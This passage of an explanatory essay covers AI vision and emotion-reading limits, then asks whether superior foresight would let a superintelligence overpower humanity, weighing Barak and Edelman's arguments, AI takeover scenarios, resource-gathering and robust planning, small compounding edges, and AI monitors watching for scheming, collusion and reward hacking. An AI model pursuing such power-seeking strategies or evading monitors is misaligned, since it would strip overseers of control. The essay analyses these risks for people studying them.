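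The gap is wider when a task requires looking again and again. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has 85 realistic pictures for 17 tasks, such as counting the fields in an aerial photograph or listing the labels along a tangled rope. The shapes are too irregular to sum up in words, so a person has to keep going back to the picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, or 9 of the 85, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. The test came out in July, before Astra. It is small, with three people and five pictures per task, but chance could hardly explain a difference of this size.

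A model may fail at such tasks even when it has received the information it needs. A typical model cuts a picture into small squares, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens to the part that writes the answer. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) tested whether a recent model, Qwen 3.8, could count 6 to 20 objects in a row ten tokens wide. A simple program that read the tokens directly got every count right. The model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens, 27% of the time when there were ten of each, and never when there were more objects than tokens.

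People also lose most of what their senses take in before they act on it, but they can look at the row of objects one by one. Enlarging part of a picture lets a model do something similar. In another experiment, the AllSpark Team gave the model an enlarged detail and asked it to find that detail in the full picture. It was right 72% of the time when it saw the two together, and 40% to 58% when it got the enlarged detail separately. Adjusting the size of pictures and showing details in context raised the average score of four models on 29 tests by about 4 points. This suggests that part of the weakness comes from how the models handle pictures, which developers can change, rather than from what the pictures contain.

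Some of these weaknesses have disappeared quickly. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. In June 2026, the best models only matched people in their twenties and thirties. In July, two newer models beat them, although the models were still worse at estimating how likely they were to be right. Any list of things AI can't see may be out of date within months.

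A model can also be accurate without seeing as people do. Human vision automatically groups marks that are similar or that seem to complete a shape. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found that many models that read charts accurately don't group marks this way, though the best commercial models matched people on completing shapes. A model that organises a picture differently may make mistakes that people wouldn't expect.

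### Faces and feelings

Cameras can pick up speech from a crisp packet, but they can read a person's feelings from their face only if the face shows those feelings. Companies have already sold software that they say can read feelings this way, and some have tried it on job applicants.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on whether facial movements reveal emotion and concluded that they are an unreliable guide. Angry people often don't scowl, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Software may therefore detect how a face moves but not what the movement means, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019).

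Suppose that people scowl 30% of the time when they are angry and 10% of the time when they aren't, and that a worker is angry 5% of the time. In 1,000 moments at work, the worker is angry in 50 and scowls in 15 of those. The worker also scowls in 95 of the other 950. A camera that detected every scowl and labeled it as anger would therefore be right in only 15 cases out of 110, or 14%. A sharper camera would not improve this, because the error comes from how weakly scowls are linked to anger.

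Barrett later tested the idea on professional actors, who have good reason to make emotions easy to read. A machine-learning analysis of photographs of them found that they portrayed the same emotion with many different facial expressions, and that similar expressions went with different emotions, according to Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*.

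This evidence shows a limit to what anyone could learn from a face alone. It applies much less to a machine that could also use the person's voice, their messages and the fact that they have just missed a train. By watching one person for years, such a machine could even learn their habits, such as going quiet when angry. Tests of faces can't show whether it would then read feelings much better than a close friend can. To check the machine's answers, researchers would also need a reliable way to find out what the person really felt.

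### Do separate skills add up?

The feats in this section came from separate systems. The network that estimates age from a retina can't recover sound from a video, and neither could help anyone find the end of a rope. But a general model doesn't have to learn all these skills itself, because it can use specialised programs as tools, as a doctor uses a scanner. Rasheed and colleagues found that a general model counts objects better with a program that marks each one in a picture, and compares distances better with one that measures depth.

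To use a tool well, a model also has to detect when the tool has made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues let AI agents write and run their own programs for analysing the pictures. The agents' scores rose to between 25% and 51%, but they often failed to detect when a program had misread a picture. Catching these errors takes the same careful looking that the models were bad at. A superintelligence would by definition be better at this, so this weakness in the systems of 2026 is not a permanent barrier.

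Models are also starting to choose what to look at. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes experiments in which Astra controlled robots and moved a camera to get the view it needed for its next step. But it could lose track of changes it had caused, such as a refrigerator left open. Its reasoning was also so slow that the scene could change before it acted.

Finding a new hidden signal is harder than using a known one. Poplin and colleagues could discover that a retina shows a person's sex because they had well over a million photographs already labelled with the person's sex. For many signals, no such records exist. To find out whether the way people walk gives early warning of some disease, someone would have to film thousands of healthy people and wait years to see who became ill. A superintelligence might make better guesses about which signals to test, and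 it would need fewer examples if it understood how the disease affects the body. But it would still have to check each guess against data from people whose health it knew.

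## What the answer changes about catastrophic risk

If a superintelligence could predict people and events only slightly better than the best human teams, some accounts of how AI could destroy humanity would no longer make sense, but others would not change.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a scenario that depends entirely on an AI's foresight. An AI confined to a box says something that makes its keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. The change in tone starts a chain of events, too complicated for anyone to follow, that ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could plan this, because chaos would make the outcome unpredictable somewhere along the chain. It adds that few people's worries about AI depend on such a scenario.

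In another story, an AI simulates someone's brain, tries thousands of sentences on the simulation and then says the one that works. AI Impacts thinks this would fail wherever the brain is chaotic, because even the best possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. But an AI could persuade people without predicting their exact thoughts, as fraudsters already do.

Many arguments for catastrophic risk require much less foresight. For example, an AI could find flaws in software faster than engineers can repair them without being able to predict elections. *The Problem*, an essay predicting that strong AIs will fall well outside the human range, compares them with the best scientists and engineers rather than the best forecasters. People who use AI to make weapons can also do the planning themselves.

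Foresight matters most if an AI tries to gain power over several years while people resist.

### An AI chief executive against people with AI advisers

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that an AI may one day far outperform everyone alive today in many fields. They doubt that this would enable it to defeat humanity, because people would have AI too. They imagine a contest between an AI with its own long-term plans and people using AIs that have only short-term goals.

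Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, like a bridge design or a program that has to pass certain tests. A company's ten-year strategy is long-term, because nobody can be confident it is good until someone has carried it out. They argue that people would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful than AIs with short-term goals in several important fields. Otherwise, people could do without the long-term AIs and still keep up.

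They think people could keep up because intelligence helps less the further ahead a planner looks. Beyond the forecast horizon, a genius does no better than anyone who knows a simple rule of thumb.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms that both employ AI engineers, one run by a person with advice from AIs and the other run by an AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to win customers. The human chief executive can follow the reasoning and later check whether the firm's market share has risen. The AI chief executive would have its biggest advantage if the best strategies were too complicated to explain, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is a good answer to every reply. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to be worth much, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly.

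They also expect long-term planning to be hard to teach. Suppose an AI in training gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. Only about 0.5% of attempts at a 50-step task will then earn a reward, so the AI has very few successes to learn from.

AI systems have since learned to do much longer tasks. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak writes that their abilities are still improving exponentially, citing a graph by the research group METR that measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. But this progress doesn't refute the 2022 argument. Writing a program that would take an engineer two days is still a short-term goal, because the program either passes its tests or fails them.

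Barak and Edelman's evidence about leaders comes from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, higher than roughly 80% of men. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, higher than roughly 88%, yet they earned a third as much as the executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

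This is weak evidence. AI Impacts points out that companies would choose the same people if they had to trade some intelligence for another quality, such as charisma. The figures also cover only whom companies hire, so they don't measure how much better a more intelligent executive would do, or what happens far outside the human range. Edelman, commenting on LessWrong as benedelman, agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay, and that its argument should lower some people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe but doesn't rule it out.

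AI Impacts also notes that it is hard to find good rules of thumb and to know when to use them. It concludes that an AI's lead over people may be smaller than expected, though Barak and Edelman haven't shown that the lead is close to zero.

### Plans that don't need a forecast

People have built railways and eradicated smallpox in the same unpredictable world that a superintelligent AI would face. They couldn't have done either if chaos made long-term planning useless. Chaos would protect people from a better planner only if they had already found nearly all the regularities that a planner can use. Nobody has shown that they have, and scientists keep finding new ones.

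A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. A shopkeeper who stocks both umbrellas and sun cream doesn't need to know next month's weather. Or suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of working. The whole plan works only 11% of the time. Giving every step an independent backup that also works 80% of the time raises that to 66%, even though the planner's predictions are no more accurate.

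An AI that couldn't foresee what would happen might still collect resources and keep its options open, because both are useful in almost any future. Nobody can say exactly what will happen to an industry over the next ten years, but a firm with plenty of cash and good technology is better placed for most of the possibilities. Similarly, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, a paper by the think tank RAND advises the United States to keep its options open because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. The AI could also correct its course as events unfolded, as the controllers of chaotic systems do.

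But backups take resources, and an AI that starts with few can't maintain many. People can also think of robust plans, because such plans are often simple. This partly supports Barak and Edelman. If the best long-term plans are simple, an AI's advantage will come mostly from carrying them out well, and people with good short-term AIs might be able to do that too.

### How a small edge grows

A planner may not need to see far ahead at all if it can make many small decisions slightly better than its rivals. Suppose a bettor wins 54% of bets at even odds and stakes 8% of their money each time. A win multiplies the money by 1.08 and a loss by 0.92, so the average growth rate is

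0.54 × ln 1.08 + 0.46 × ln 0.92 ≈ 0.0032,

or about 0.32% a bet. After 1,000 independent bets, the bettor will typically have about 25 times the original sum. Luck still matters a lot, and there is about an 11% chance of ending with less than at the start.

Forecasting contests could easily miss an edge of a few percentage points. If an event's true probability is 54%, a forecaster who says 54% has an expected Brier score only 0.0016 better than a rival who says 50%, and confirming that lead would take about 2,500 questions. So two forecasters could tie in a 100-question contest even though one could make a lot of money betting against the other.

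In practice, the growth would soon slow down because large bets move prices. If buying a contract that pays $1 pushes its price up from 50 to 52 cents, the bettor's edge halves and the best possible growth rate falls to about a quarter of what it was. At that rate, the money would only slightly more than double over 1,000 bets.

Bets may also win or lose together, for example if they all depend on the same election. Suppose the 1,000 bets come in groups of ten that always have the same result. Staking 8% on each bet would put 80% of the money on a single event, which would soon ruin the bettor. The bettor should stake 8% on each group instead, but the typical gain would then be only 38%.

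Rivals with the same tools could eliminate the edge. If they also know that the chance is 54%, they will buy until the price reaches 54 cents, and nobody will profit from that knowledge.

The example fits a struggle for power less well than it fits decisions a company makes thousands of times, such as which experiments to run. A struggle for power could depend on one or two large gambles, and people might shut an AI down after its first failure. Still, many short-term advantages can add up to a long-term one, so an AI might gain a dominant position without making a brilliant ten-year plan. Barak and Edelman could reply that choosing investments for the next week is a short-term goal by their definition, so people could use AIs for this too.

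### Knowing who will win but not how

As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, a person who plays the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. The highest chess rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best programs are rated above 3600, according to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, a player rated *d* points below their opponent can expect to score

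1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points a game. For a gap of 718, that is about one point in every 63 games. (Programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other, so the comparison with people is rough.)

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains how someone can be sure of the result without knowing the moves. The name refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a character much cleverer than himself. A spectator might give a probability to each move that the chess computer Deep Blue could make next. If another player, RandomBlue, picked its moves at random according to those probabilities, the spectator's forecast of the next move would be the same for both players, but the spectator would expect Deep Blue to play far better. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably based on something the spectator missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue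 is probably a mistake.

This is a problem for any safety plan that depends on anticipating what an AI will do. If engineers block every harmful action they can think of, a smarter system may find one they missed. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* warns that people might be able to predict that a superintelligence will achieve its goals but not which actions it will take, so they couldn't foresee the side effects.

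Plans that limit what an AI can do are less vulnerable to this problem. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice can know this without understanding chess, because the program has no arm. It is much harder to be sure what an AI can't do if it has access to the internet and talks to millions of people.

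The chess analogy can't show that an AI would win a conflict with humanity, however. Spectators expect Deep Blue to win because they know how strong it is at chess, but there is no comparable record of conflicts between AIs and societies. Resources also matter, since even a perfect chess player can't win with only a king. To infer that the AI would win, people need reason to think it is stronger in the conflict as a whole, given what each side starts with.

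### The same tools for the defenders

Better forecasts and sensors would also help people who watch for danger. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps, and monitors have a 10% chance of noticing each one. If these chances are independent, the monitors will notice at least one step 88% of the time. If better sensors raised the chance to 20% per step, that figure would rise to about 99%. But if all the monitors have the same blind spot, they may miss every step.

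An attacker, however, may need only one weak point. If a country has 100 vital computer systems and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Cutting the risk for each system to 0.1% lowers the overall chance to about 10%. Barak and Edelman hope AI tools will help people write far more software that is mathematically proven to meet its specification. They think AI safety researchers have concentrated on giving AIs good values and paid too little attention to this kind of prevention, which would also protect people from human criminals. But a proof doesn't protect against dangers that the specification leaves out.

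The defenders also have to trust their own AIs. A critic of the essay warned that AIs meant to defend people might help to disempower them instead. Edelman replied by asking whether this assumed that those AIs had long-term goals. He and Barak think that training an AI on short-term tasks usually won't produce such goals. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word of a text. When it writes, it could make its later words easy to predict by repeating "blah" forever, but it doesn't, because its training rewarded each prediction separately. This example is less reassuring about newer models, which developers also reward for completing whole tasks. Barak's 2026 post lists reward hacking, in which a model gets rewarded without doing what its developers wanted, among the problems that nobody has fully solved.

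Developers already use some AI models to monitor others. Barak wrote in March 2026 that this was possible because models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, and he called this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety. He said researchers must keep checking, because a scheming model's values would be hard even to measure. Monitoring also helps little if nobody acts on the warnings, and Barak thought the worst news was that governments and other institutions were not preparing for AI.

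If the dangerous AI were also the best forecaster in the world, the defenders would have to rely on weaker ones. Their disadvantage would then depend on the gap between the best AI and their own AIs, which could be much smaller than the gap between the best AI and unaided people. Edelman says deterrence and cooperation could work with an AI that has bad goals, as they do with people, as long as it isn't significantly more capable than its human-run opponents.

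### What each side would have to show

Anyone who expects a catastrophe because of an AI's superior foresight has to show that the AI would out-predict its opponents on questions that matter in a struggle for power, even if they had good forecasting systems of their own. Showing that predictions could be much better than they are now isn't enough. But fears about an AI's skill at science or hacking, or about the number of copies it could run, don't depend on superior foresight, so even proof that human forecasters had reached the limit of what can be predicted wouldn't refute them.

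Anyone who expects unpredictability to keep people safe has to show that greater intelligence stops improving whole plans, including those with backups and frequent corrections, and not just distant forecasts. Barak and Edelman suggest studying how noise and unpredictability affect AIs that learn by trial and error, and whether more complex models still outperform simpler ones in such conditions. They would also need evidence that people with short-term AIs can match a long-term planner in practice, and that those AIs keep acting in their users' interests.
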